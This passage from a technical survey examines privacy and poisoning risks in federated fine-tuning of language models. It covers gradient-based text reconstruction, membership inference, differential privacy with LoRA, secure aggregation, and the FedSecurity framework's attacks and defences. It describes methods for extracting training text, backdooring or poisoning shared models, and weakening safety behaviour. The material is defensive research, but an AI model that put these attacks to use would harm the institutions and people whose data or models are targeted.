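The last step, which Shrikanth and colleagues call peeling, makes it possible to recover text from large mixtures. One test mixed 128 film-review sentences from four clients, with 2,048 tokens in all. The model, Pythia-160M, uses vectors of only 768 numbers, so a span test would have accepted everything. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes found another 49, for a total of 78 per cent. The best result for a mixture with up to four times as many tokens as the vector length was 80 per cent.

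DAGER recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests, even with small mixtures, which seems to contradict its earlier scores. The last token of each sentence may partly explain this. In next-token training, that token is a target but never an input, so a span test cannot find it. A reconstruction missing only that token would get a high ROUGE score but would not count as an exact match.

The new attack also has limits. With 512 sentences in the mixture, it recovered just over 40 per cent of them, and the rate approached zero as mixtures grew further. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100 per cent precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is genuine. That held in tests that varied the number of clients and sentences. But precision fell to 80 per cent when they raised the maximum email length to 64 tokens, and to 67 per cent at 96 tokens.

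The attack also needs full fine-tuning, because LoRA normally freezes the embedding layer that reveals the tokens. It works best on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, whose attention and feed-forward parts receive the same input in parallel. On models that run these parts in sequence, a reduced version of the attack recovered text with lower precision. The threat is therefore greatest when a small federation fully fine-tunes a model with the parallel design on short texts, and each client contributes little text per round.

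Shrikanth and colleagues assume that each client sends one raw gradient, but they also report the same recovery in 20 tests that varied the number of local steps and the step size.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA in the finished model

Clients can also look for training data in the finished model, without using any updates. Outsiders can do the same if the service gives them the model's probability for each token. The evidence on these attacks comes mainly from models that one party trained alone, but a federation's shared model could be vulnerable to them too.

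Most membership tests for fine-tuned models compare the fine-tuned model with the original one. If fine-tuning made a text much more predictable, the text may have been in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging this improvement over a whole text hides much of the evidence. In one experiment, the average improvement per token was 0.39 for training texts and 0.33 for other texts. The largest improvements occurred about equally often in both groups, because they came from specialist words the model had learned from the dataset as a whole.

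The test therefore compared the two models over many short stretches of text and counted how many favoured membership. Across eleven datasets, it identified 14.6 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best earlier test.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked only at positions where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token was wrong. Even there, fine-tuning often made the correct token more probable if the text was a member of the fine-tuning data. Their attack, EZ-MIA, divides the sum of the increases in log-probability at these positions by the sum of the decreases. For changes of +0.4, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.6/0.3 = 2. A higher score suggests membership.

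EZ-MIA was used to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on news articles from the XSum dataset. The table shows the share of members that the attack found at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, where guessing would find 1 per cent.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA greatly reduced the leak in all three models, and on GPT-2 the attack was hardly better than guessing. But the protection weakened as the models grew, and it also depended on the data. When Llama-2-7B was trained with rank-16 LoRA on a different news dataset, AG News, EZ-MIA found 46.7 per cent of members. The GPT-2 result is therefore a poor guide to how much LoRA models of the size federations now use would reveal.

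None of these models came from federated training. Averaging several clients' updates might make any one text harder to detect, while many rounds of training on the same small dataset might make it easier. A client that ran the test on a shared model would learn only that someone had trained on the text, not who, unless there were just two clients or the text itself indicated its owner.

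## Differential privacy and secure aggregation as defences against data leakage

Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that nobody can learn much about one person's data from an update or a finished model. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the sum of the updates. A federation can use either or both, but each makes malicious clients harder to catch.

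### What differential privacy guarantees

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, because each output must then have nearly the same probability under both datasets. The δ allows a small exception to this guarantee, and experiments often set it to 0.00001.

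A differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Neighbouring datasets differ in one training example under record-level protection, and in all of one client's data under client-level protection. If δ is zero, a record-level ε of 1 guarantees only an ε of 500 for a client with 500 examples, which is practically no protection. For a patient with 50 notes in a hospital's data, it guarantees only an ε of 50.

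The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the clients trust the server, it can add noise to the combined update. This protects them from one another and from users of the finished model, but the server still sees every raw update. If they don't trust it, each client must add enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. With 100 clients, the sum contains ten times as much noise as a trusted server would add, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources.

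The usual algorithm for record-level protection, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. The client calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the model.

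Clipping limits the norm of each example's gradient to C, so adding noise proportional to C can hide whether the example was in the training data. For client-level protection, the limit applies to each client's whole update instead.

The noise can be much larger than the gradient. In the Llama-2-7B example with 16,777,216 trainable parameters, if σ = 1, C = 1 and the batch size is 200, the noise has a length of about 20, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. The model can still learn because noise from different steps partly cancels out, while gradients that keep pointing the same way add up.

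Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε grows. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) adds up ε and δ separately across rounds. More careful accounting shows that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step's ε is small.

### What the guarantee means for membership inference

A membership test sorts outputs into those that suggest a text was in the training data and those that do not. Let S be the outputs for which the attacker answers "member". If the text was in the data, the probability of S is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Substituting these rates into the definition gives the bound in *That which we call private* (2019):

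true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 1, δ is negligible and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, an attacker can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. In the earlier example with 100 members among 10,000 records, the test would wrongly flag 99 non-members and, on average, correctly flag at most about three members.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives a related limit. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data and δ is zero, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). The table shows both limits.

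| ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | Most members found at 0.1% false positives | Highest accuracy with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 95% |
| 6 | No useful limit | 40% | 99.8% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit | Over 99.99% |

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record, so real attacks often fall well short of them. The 2024 paper proves that, when the training set is a random half of a larger pool, an algorithm can keep the accuracy of membership guesses to two-thirds without satisfying differential privacy for any finite ε. An attack can therefore fail even when ε is large, although a large ε doesn't guarantee that it will.

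### ProjRes under added noise

Deng and colleagues state in their abstract that ProjRes, their membership test based on the span of a gradient, remains effective under "strong differential privacy defenses". They used a clipping limit of 1 and four values of σ, but report no ε or δ and do not say whether they protected records or clients.

The table gives an approximate ε for a single gradient at δ = 0.00001, assuming that each example's gradient was clipped and that σ is the noise multiplier in DP-SGD. The other columns show results for BERT-Base on CoLA, with the AUC measured after one pass through the data.

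| σ | Calculated ε | AUC, batch of 1 | AUC, batch of 16 | Model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 5,400 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 51% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 56% |

ProjRes succeeded only in settings where the calculated privacy guarantee was practically meaningless, so its results do not contradict the membership bound. "Strong" is the wrong word for those settings. At a σ of 1 or more, the attack did no better than guessing.

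The accuracy results support a different criticism, that noise ruined the model in this experiment before it provided a useful guarantee. Without noise, the model was right 91 per cent of the time. Noise with a σ of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to about chance but still allowed a perfect attack on a batch of one. The experiment's settings may be partly responsible, since other researchers have trained accurate models with an ε of 1.

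An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the gradient was safe. With a σ of 1, the best possible test could reach an AUC of 0.76 in the worst case. Noise moves the true inputs out of the gradient's exact span, which defeats ProjRes but might not defeat an attack that allowed for noise. Deng and colleagues suggest developing such an attack.

Another defence tested against ProjRes is gradient pruning, in which the client sends only the largest gradient entries. Removing 99 per cent of entries lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, but ProjRes still had an AUC of 1.00 against a batch of one after the first pass. Pruning alone gives no guarantee against better attacks.

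### Why noise multiplies in LoRA

LoRA creates a problem for differential privacy because the model uses the product of two noisy matrices. If a client adds noise ξ_B to B and ξ_A to A, the product becomes

(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + B ξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A

Doubling the noise doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one. For square matrices, the last term becomes larger than ξ_B A once the noise in each entry exceeds the typical size of A's entries. One training step rarely adds that much, but the noise builds up over thousands of steps.

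Sun, Li and colleagues compared the last term with the noise from full fine-tuning, using a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8. At a σ of 0.99, which gave an ε of 6 in one of their set-ups, LoRA produced about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning. The last term also grows with rank. In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), the variance of the noise in the product rose from 38 at rank 8 to 606 at rank 128.

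Sun, Li and colleagues therefore propose FFA-LoRA, which freezes A at its random starting value A₀. The product is then BA₀ + ξ_B A₀, so no noise is multiplied by other noise. In their main test, three clients with very different data trained RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary LoRA's accuracy fell from 82 per cent without noise to 34 per cent at an ε of 1, about chance for three labels. FFA-LoRA's accuracy fell from 85 to 75 per cent. On SST-2, a simpler sentiment classification task, both methods lost about 2 points.

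More noise in the product of LoRA's two matrices does not always lower accuracy. In another of Sun, Li and colleagues' tests at an ε of 1, ordinary LoRA scored 58 per cent at rank 2 and 81 per cent at rank 8, although the higher rank should produce more noise. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found that differential privacy harmed full fine-tuning much more than LoRA, which has far fewer parameters that need noise.

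*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each client alternate between training B and training A, to avoid the drawbacks of freezing A. Only one matrix then receives noise at each step. The method also smooths the noisy gradients, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because smoothing uses no further private data. With RoBERTa-Base on MNLI at an ε of 1, it scored 82.4 per cent, against 81.1 for FFA-LoRA and 79.9 for ordinary LoRA.

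That last score is far above the 34 per cent that Sun, Li and colleagues reported for ordinary LoRA at the same ε. The experiments used different models, optimisers and data splits, and their privacy guarantees also differed. Sun, Li and colleagues protect every update that the server receives. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the ε for the server is larger than the ε for outsiders by a factor of √(N/q), where N is the number of clients and q is the share taking part in each round. With 20 clients and a fifth taking part, the factor is 10. If the reported ε of 1 applies to outsiders, as the theorem suggests, the server's ε is 10, at which the membership bound offers almost no protection.

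### The accuracy cost for larger models

*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models and found that the loss in performance from differential privacy depended heavily on the task. In its method, FedASK, clients train only matrix B with noise, and the server then uses compressed versions of the clients' matrix products to update both B and A. The table shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

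| Model and test | Method | No noise | ε = 6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | FedAvg | 45.1 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | FFA-LoRA | 46.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | FedASK | 46.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | FedAvg | 48.5 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | FFA-LoRA | 48.4 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | FedASK | 50.0 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

Noise lowered MMLU scores by at most about 4 points, but even the best method lost more than half its GSM8K score at an ε of 1. A likely explanation is that the pre-trained model already had most of the knowledge that MMLU tests but had to learn much of the mathematics during fine-tuning. A test of existing knowledge can therefore understate how much differential privacy impairs fine-tuning, because noise that prevents new learning may barely affect the score.

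Wen and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers the final shared matrices. Their noise formula relies on combining many clients' contributions, so it does not guarantee the same ε against a server that sees each contribution separately.

Xu and colleagues describe their privacy guarantees as strong, but their ε of 25 puts no useful limit on membership inference. They also call a larger ε "stricter", although it gives weaker privacy. Their formula sets the noise for releasing one matrix once, and they describe no accounting for privacy loss over the 200 rounds of training. Even with this weak guarantee, Llama-2-7B trained with FedAvg fell from 38.1 to 22.7 on CRASS, a test of reasoning about hypothetical events, though it lost only about 2 points on MMLU.

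Results for smaller models look better. *FedMentor* (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on mental health text. For the group of data with the strictest protection, two measures of text similarity stayed within 0.2 of their values without noise, but the share of safe answers fell from 96 to 92 per cent.

### How secure aggregation hides updates

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients want to add up the updates 5, 7 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 15, and clients 2 and 3 share 22.

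| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 +15 | 60 |
| 2 | 7 | −40 +22 | −11 |
| 3 | 9 | −15 −22 | −28 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server can compute the sum, 21, but not any client's update. In practice, clients convert their updates to whole numbers and use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked number looks random. Each pair of clients needs to agree only on a short secret seed, from which both generate the same long mask.

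If a client disconnects, its masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore split their seeds into shares beforehand, so that enough of the others can reconstruct a missing client's masks. *FederBoost* (2020) describes how a dishonest server could exploit this by falsely claiming that a client had disconnected, collecting the shares and unmasking that client's update. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own, and honest clients never reveal shares of both kinds of mask for the same client. The original protocol takes five rounds of communication, but large institutions that reliably stay connected could use a simpler version.

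Deng and colleagues consider secure aggregation impractical for federated language models and did not test it. Their view is less convincing when clients use LoRA, because its updates are small. In the Llama-2-7B example with ten clients, each client would generate about 168 million random numbers per round, which should take an ordinary computer seconds at most. At four bytes per masked number, each client would send about 67 megabytes. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) also relies on LoRA's small updates to make homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up encrypted updates, feasible. *Flamingo* (2023) notes that encrypting large updates this way is less efficient than masking them.

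Secure aggregation doesn't protect the sum, so colluding clients can subtract their own updates from it. In the example, clients 1 and 2 could together work out that client 3 sent 9.

The sum may also reveal that a client trained on a particular text, but not which client. If four clients each send the gradient of 16 sentences, the average has the same form as one gradient of 64 sentences. ProjRes still worked perfectly at a batch size of 64 in the earlier tests with wide trainable layers.

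The finished model can also leak training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted training text from the shared model simply by having it generate text. Larger models leaked more, and tracking how the shared model changed during training made the attack stronger. Secure aggregation's masks cannot prevent this, because every client receives the unmasked model.

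Secure aggregation lets each client add less noise for differential privacy than it would need on its own. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that a trusted server would have used, the noise in the sum has the full standard deviation, and the server never sees the weakly protected individual updates. The privacy guarantee weakens if some clients leave out their noise or reveal it to the server.

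### Why hidden updates make poisoning harder to stop

Suppose client 3 sends an update of 900 instead of 9. The server receives a sum of 912 and can tell that something is wrong, but not which client is responsible. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that masking lets an attacker submit any parameters. Krum, FoolsGold, Safe-FedLLM and FedGraph need to examine individual updates, so a server that sees only the sum cannot run them in their usual form. The server can still use RFA, which needs only weighted sums, or repair the combined model.

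Noise also makes updates harder to inspect, even without masks. Suppose that each client in the Llama-2-7B example clips its update to length C and adds noise with a σ of 1. Two honest updates would then be about 5,800C apart, although they could differ by at most 2C before the noise was added. A rule such as Krum would therefore choose almost at random.

### Ways to check hidden updates

A client can send a zero-knowledge proof that its update meets a condition, without revealing the update. The simplest conditions are that every number lies within a range or that the update's length is below a limit. These stop model replacement and other attacks that rely on oversized updates, but not data poisoning or sign flipping, which can produce updates of normal length. With LoRA, the proof should also cover the product BA, since separate limits on B and A leave the gap described earlier. FFA-LoRA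 would make this easier because A is fixed and public.

Checking clients' updates adds computation and communication. According to *Armadillo* (2025), the earlier protocol ACORN-robust needs at least six rounds of communication between the server and all the clients for each sum, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Armadillo is designed to need fewer rounds while preventing malicious clients from disrupting the sum. The paper also warns that some earlier protocols were presented as protecting privacy against a malicious server without proof that this still held once checks on the updates were added.

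In *PRECAD* (2021), each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly check the update's length without either seeing the whole update, then add noise for differential privacy. If the two servers colluded, they could recover every update.

Proofs can also cover the server's work. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets anyone check that the server applied the published aggregation rule to all the submitted updates. This would prevent a server from secretly changing the result to add a backdoor. But its privacy claim covers only what public verifiers and other clients can learn, so it does not protect updates from a curious server.

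Trusted hardware can run more complicated rules. Clients encrypt their updates so that only an approved program inside a protected part of the server's processor can read them. That program could run Krum or a trained classifier and release only the combined update. Clients have to trust the program and the hardware's manufacturer. Google's newer keyboard system relies on similar hardware, with the limitations described earlier.

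The server can also run secure aggregation within random groups of clients and compare the group sums, much as in bucketing. Smaller groups make attackers easier to find but hide each client among fewer others. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, about 42 per cent of groups of five would contain an attacker. For groups of ten, this rises to about 67 per cent, so a rule that trusts the majority of groups would usually fail. Averaging within a group also dilutes an unusual update, which makes it harder to spot. Three laboratories could not use this method, because any division would leave at least one of them alone in a group, with its update exposed.

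## FedSecurity: simulating attacks and defences in FedML

Most of the experiments described so far used attacks, models and data that each research group set up itself. FedSecurity puts nine attacks and sixteen defences in one program, so researchers can run different combinations of them on the same federation.

FedSecurity is part of FedML, an open-source library. According to MIT Media Lab's *FedML*, the library was meant to help researchers develop federated learning algorithms and compare them fairly. It can simulate a federation in a single process or across several processors, and connect real organisations, phones or other devices. Because FedML handles data loading, training and communication, FedSecurity's users only have to write the attack or defence they want to study.

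*FedMLSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the module under that name, with two parts called FedMLAttacker and FedMLDefender. By June 2024, they had renamed the module FedSecurity and its parts FedAttacker and FedDefender. FedML's *Overview*, the module's main documentation page, still uses the old names.

### One simulated round

FedAttacker and FedDefender add steps to an ordinary round of training without changing the rest of it. If every type of attack and defence were switched on, a round would run as follows:

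1. FedAttacker changes the training data of the malicious clients.
2. All clients train and send their models to the server.
3. FedAttacker tries to reconstruct training data from the clients' models and the previous shared model.
4. FedAttacker replaces the malicious clients' models with poisoned ones.
5. FedDefender removes, changes or reweights the clients' models.
6. The server combines the models, either with its usual rule or with a robust one such as RFA.
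7. FedDefender changes the combined model, for instance by clipping it and adding noise, as CRFL does.

Suppose ten clients train honestly and the user has chosen a random attack by one client, with m-Krum as the defence. After the ten models reach the server, FedAttacker overwrites one of them with random numbers. With m set to 5, m-Krum then selects five models, and FedAvg averages them.

FedAttacker poisons models at the server, so it has access to every honest client's model. This helps simulate attacks such as MinMax, which need that information, but a real malicious client would rarely have it. To get a realistic result, a user has to write the attack so that it doesn't use the other clients' models.

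The order of the steps also limits the privacy tests FedSecurity can run. FedAttacker reconstructs data in step 3, before any defence has run, and FedDefender works only at the server, so any noise it adds in step 5 or 7 cannot protect clients from the server. This is realistic, since a curious server would also have the raw updates, but FedSecurity has no built-in step for defences that clients apply before sending their updates, such as adding noise to them or masking them.

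### Selecting an attack and a defence

Users make their choices in a configuration file. Han and colleagues give one sample for a random attack and another for m-Krum:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `enable_attack` | true | Switch FedAttacker on |
| `attack_type` | byzantine | Send arbitrary models |
| `attack_mode` | random | Fill them with random numbers |
| `byzantine_client_num` | 1 | Use one malicious client |
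| `enable_defense` | true | Switch FedDefender on |
| `defense_type` | krum | Use Krum or m-Krum |
| `krum_param_m` | 5 | Keep five models |
| `byzantine_client_num` | 1 | Assume one malicious client |

Both samples include the number of malicious clients, so the defence starts with the correct number. A real server would have to guess it. Krum would compare each update with too many neighbours if the guess were too low, and with too few if it were too high. A fair test should therefore also give the defence some wrong numbers.

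Other lines of the file set the model, dataset, optimiser and number of rounds. FedML's *Attacks* gives a complete example in which four clients, one of them malicious, train a simple classifier of handwritten digits for ten rounds. FedML's *FedAVG, MNIST, Logistic Regression, and Defenses* has a similar example with Krum and five clients, the smallest number for which Krum's guarantee covers one attacker. The attack is off in that example, so it can show only how Krum affects training when there is no attack. To test Krum against an attack, the user has to switch both on.

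### Adding a new attack or defence

To add an attack, a user decides whether it poisons data, poisons models or reconstructs data, then writes a class with the matching function. The user also adds the attack's name to a list that determines when FedAttacker runs it.

Adding a defence works the same way, except that the user chooses whether it runs before, during or after aggregation. Some defences need functions at more than one stage. Han and colleagues give an example of a defence that runs only before aggregation, but tell users to register it with the function for defences that run after aggregation. This is probably a mistake, and following the instruction could stop the defence from running at the right time.

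In an undated copy of the code (*FedSecurity / defense / defense_base.py*), a defence receives a list with one entry per client, containing the client's number of examples and its named parameters. A before-aggregation function must return a list in the same format. An on-aggregation function also receives the optimiser's usual aggregation rule, so it can change the inputs and then call that rule, or combine the models without it.

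The class also includes a function for listing the clients that a defence flags as malicious. A researcher could use it to calculate what share of attackers a defence detects and what share of honest clients it wrongly rejects, but Han and colleagues report neither rate in their experiments.

### Attacks and defences included

| Category | Methods |
|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Byzantine attacks (zero, random and flipped), A Little Is Enough, model replacement, lazy worker |
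| Data poisoning | Label flipping, edge-case backdoors |
| Data reconstruction | Deep Leakage from Gradients, Inverting Gradients, Revealing Labels |
| Defences before aggregation | Krum and m-Krum, Bulyan, median, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, residual reweighting, norm clipping, centred clipping, weak differential privacy, SLSGD, FL-WBC, anomaly detection |
| Defences during aggregation | RFA, geometric median, robust learning rate, SLSGD |
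| Defences after aggregation | CRFL, centred clipping |

A lazy worker submits a made-up model so that it can benefit from the shared model without training. The robust learning rate defence reverses the server's step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction of change.

FedSecurity's reconstruction attacks date from 2019 to 2021, before DAGER. One of them, Deep Leakage from Gradients, uses gradient matching, which works poorly on text. A low recovery rate in FedSecurity would therefore be poor evidence that a language model's updates are safe.

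FedSecurity's attacks do not include membership inference, which appears in neither FedML's documentation nor the list of attacks in the copy of the code. A user could write a membership test as a reconstruction attack, since the function for reconstruction attacks receives the information that a test such as ProjRes needs, but would also have to supply the members and non-members to test it on.

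The code does not fully reproduce every method in the table. In A Little Is Enough, malicious clients can train a backdoor into the model while keeping each parameter within the normal range. According to its comments, the code in *FedSecurity / attack / backdoor_attack.py* omits the backdoor training, so it can only disturb the model.

That file also estimates the normal range from the malicious clients' own parameters, so with only one malicious client the measured spread is zero and the attack cannot shift the parameters. It returns a single long list of numbers, but the defences expect a separate set of named parameters for each client. A researcher would have to fix both problems before using this version to test a defence.

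### The ten experiments

Han and colleagues ran ten experiments, all with FedAvg. The first seven were simulations without large language models. Unless the table shows otherwise, these used ten clients and trained the image classifier ResNet20 on the photographs in CIFAR10. All but the fourth used non-IID data (α = 0.5). The table shows malicious clients in brackets.

| | Model and data | Clients | Attack | Defence | Result |
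|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 10 (1) | Random, zero, flipped, label flipping | None | Random and zero attacks did the most damage |
| 2 | Same | 10 (0) | None | m-Krum, FoolsGold, RFA | Defences reduced accuracy, RFA most of all |
| 3 | Same | 10 (1) | Label flipping, random | Same three | FoolsGold helped slightly against label flipping, while RFA made it worse; m-Krum countered the random attack |
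| 4 | Same, with IID data | 10 (1) | Random | Same three | m-Krum came close to the accuracy without an attack |
| 5 | ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 100 (10) | Random | Same three | m-Krum again came close |
| 6 | ResNet56 on CIFAR100, RNN on Shakespeare, CNN on handwriting | 10 (1) | Random | Same three | m-Krum failed on Shakespeare and FoolsGold on handwriting |
| 7 | ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 10 (1, 2 or 3) | Random | m-Krum | Accuracy hardly changed with the number of attackers |
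| 8 | BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 10 (1) | Model replacement | m-Krum | Accuracy moved closer to its level without an attack |
| 9 | Pythia-1B, PubMedQA | 7 (1) | Byzantine | m-Krum | The defence reduced the rise in test loss |
| 10 | Simple classifier, handwritten digits | 70 (7) | Random | m-Krum | The defence reduced the damage |

Han and colleagues present the results as graphs, without giving final accuracies in the text or mentioning repeated runs. Readers can see large differences between the methods but cannot tell whether small ones are due to chance.

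The first experiment's results follow largely from how the attacks work. When one of ten similar clients has its change flipped, the average change is still 80 per cent of its normal size. The zero and random attacks replace the client's whole model, so they can also damage what the shared model learned in earlier rounds.

In the label-flipping attack, the malicious client mislabelled two of CIFAR10's ten categories, labelling cats as trucks and birds as cars. If the data had been split evenly, this would have changed only about 2 per cent of all training labels. The experiment did not measure accuracy on cats and birds separately, so a small fall in overall accuracy could hide a large fall in those two categories.

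Han and colleagues used the random attack for most of the remaining experiments because it did the most damage. But the damage an attack does when there is no defence is a poor measure of how hard it is to stop. A model full of random numbers usually lies far from every honest client's model, so a defence that measures distance can easily reject it. An attack that does less damage but produces models more like those of honest clients could be a much harder test of a defence.

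In the seventh experiment, with ten clients and m = 5, the limit given earlier for m-Krum, (n − m)/2 − 1, is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one attacker. m-Krum still worked with up to three attackers, but they sent random weights, which are far from the worst possible attack. The guarantee has to hold against the worst attack, so this result doesn't show that it is too cautious.

Han and colleagues describe a rule that keeps the m models with the lowest scores, which is Multi-Krum, but they take their limit on the number of attackers from Blanchard and colleagues' proof for the original m-Krum. The later guarantee for an adapted Multi-Krum would allow up to four attackers among ten.

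### Tests on language models

Han and colleagues used BERT and Pythia-1B to show that FedSecurity also works with language models. BERT sorted online discussion group messages from the 20 Newsgroups dataset by topic. In each round, one of ten clients carried out a model-replacement attack, and the m-Krum defence kept five of the ten models. With m-Krum, accuracy rose towards its level without an attack.

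Han and colleagues report accuracy but not the attack success rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor worked or whether m-Krum removed it. The attack evidently lowered accuracy enough for a recovery to be visible, which suggests it disrupted training more than a well-designed backdoor would. Model replacement also usually enlarges the malicious update, which makes it easy for m-Krum to reject.

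The other test fine-tuned Pythia-1B to answer biomedical questions from PubMedQA, a dataset of 212,269 questions. The clients trained on the artificial subset, whose questions were generated automatically, and evaluation used the labelled subset. One of seven clients sent a Byzantine update in each round, and m-Krum kept two of the seven models. The attack greatly increased the test loss, and m-Krum reduced the increase.

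Test loss can reveal that an attack has broken the model, but not how many questions the model answers correctly or whether its answers have become unsafe. Ye and colleagues' attack, described earlier, greatly reduced safety while barely affecting helpfulness, so a general measure of performance could miss it.

With m = 2, the server also discarded at least four honest models in every round. If seven hospitals had different kinds of patients, the shared model might rarely learn from some of the hospitals. The average test loss could still be low if the test questions resembled data from the hospitals m-Krum usually chose.

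Both language tests used only one defence, m-Krum. Han and colleagues left out defences that store past updates, such as FoolsGold, because the stored history could take too much memory with language models. But a running total for each of the seven clients, at four bytes per parameter, would take only about 28 gigabytes. The server had eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, although training would have used some of that. The median, RFA and norm clipping don't need a history of each client's updates, so they avoid this memory problem.

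They also chose m-Krum because it had performed consistently in most of their earlier experiments. The main exception was the Shakespeare test, their only earlier test on text, in which the model stopped improving. Han and colleagues suggest that m-Krum may have dropped clients whose models mattered in the first few rounds. The language tests do not show whether this could also happen with a pre-trained model and clients whose text differs more.

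### The cost of defending when nobody attacks

The second experiment matters most in practice. All ten clients were honest, but accuracy fell when the server used a defence, and it fell most with RFA. Han and colleagues suggest this happens because the defences exclude or reweight honest clients' models, or replace the ordinary average.

Han and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are impractical, because attacks are rare and the defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Their experiment is too narrow to support this, since it tested only three defences on one model and one dataset. Other defences have reduced accuracy less. In a handwriting test by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, a well-chosen clipping limit hardly changed accuracy, and ProtegoFed lowered it by less than one percentage point when all the data were clean.

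Whether a defence is worth the loss of accuracy also depends on how likely and how harmful an attack is. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 2 points in a run without an attack and prevents a loss of 30 points in a run with one. It improves average accuracy if attackers target more than one run in sixteen. If an attack could make a medical chatbot give dangerous advice, accuracy would not fully measure the harm, and the defence could be worth using even if attacks were much rarer.

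Han and colleagues propose that a practical defence should first check whether an attack has happened and, if it has, remove only the malicious clients' models. They have developed one such method, which FedSecurity includes as "anomaly detection", but none of the ten experiments tests it. This approach would avoid the drawbacks of a permanent defence, but it would miss any attack that did not trigger the first check. These might include attacks that keep updates within the normal range, or that use poisoned data which produce ordinary-looking updates.

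### What the experiments leave out

FedSecurity's software covers far more than its experiments do. Han and colleagues tested only three of the sixteen defences (m-Krum, FoolsGold and RFA) and none of the data reconstruction attacks. They list FedProx, FedOPT, FedNOVA and several other optimisers as compatible, but used only FedAvg.

The choice of server optimiser could change the results. FedOPT with Adam, for example, scales each parameter's step according to the size of that parameter's recent changes. A small but steady malicious push on a parameter that honest clients rarely change could then become a full-sized step. A defence that works with FedAvg may therefore block less of an attack with FedOPT.

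None of the experiments tests whether poisoned data can weaken a model's refusals. BERT was used to classify messages, and Pythia-1B is a pre-trained model without safety training, so neither had refusals that poisoning could weaken. A user could use FedAttacker's data-poisoning function to replace a client's training text, but would also need a chat model and a way to score the safety of its answers.

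Han and colleagues don't mention LoRA either. The built-in defences are general-purpose rules that would treat B and A as ordinary parameters and would not check their product. A user could add Gradient Assembly Poisoning as a model-poisoning attack, and a check on the product as a before-aggregation defence, because the functions for both receive each client's named parameters.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that FedSecurity does not support asynchronous federated learning, in which the server does not wait for all the clients, or vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people.

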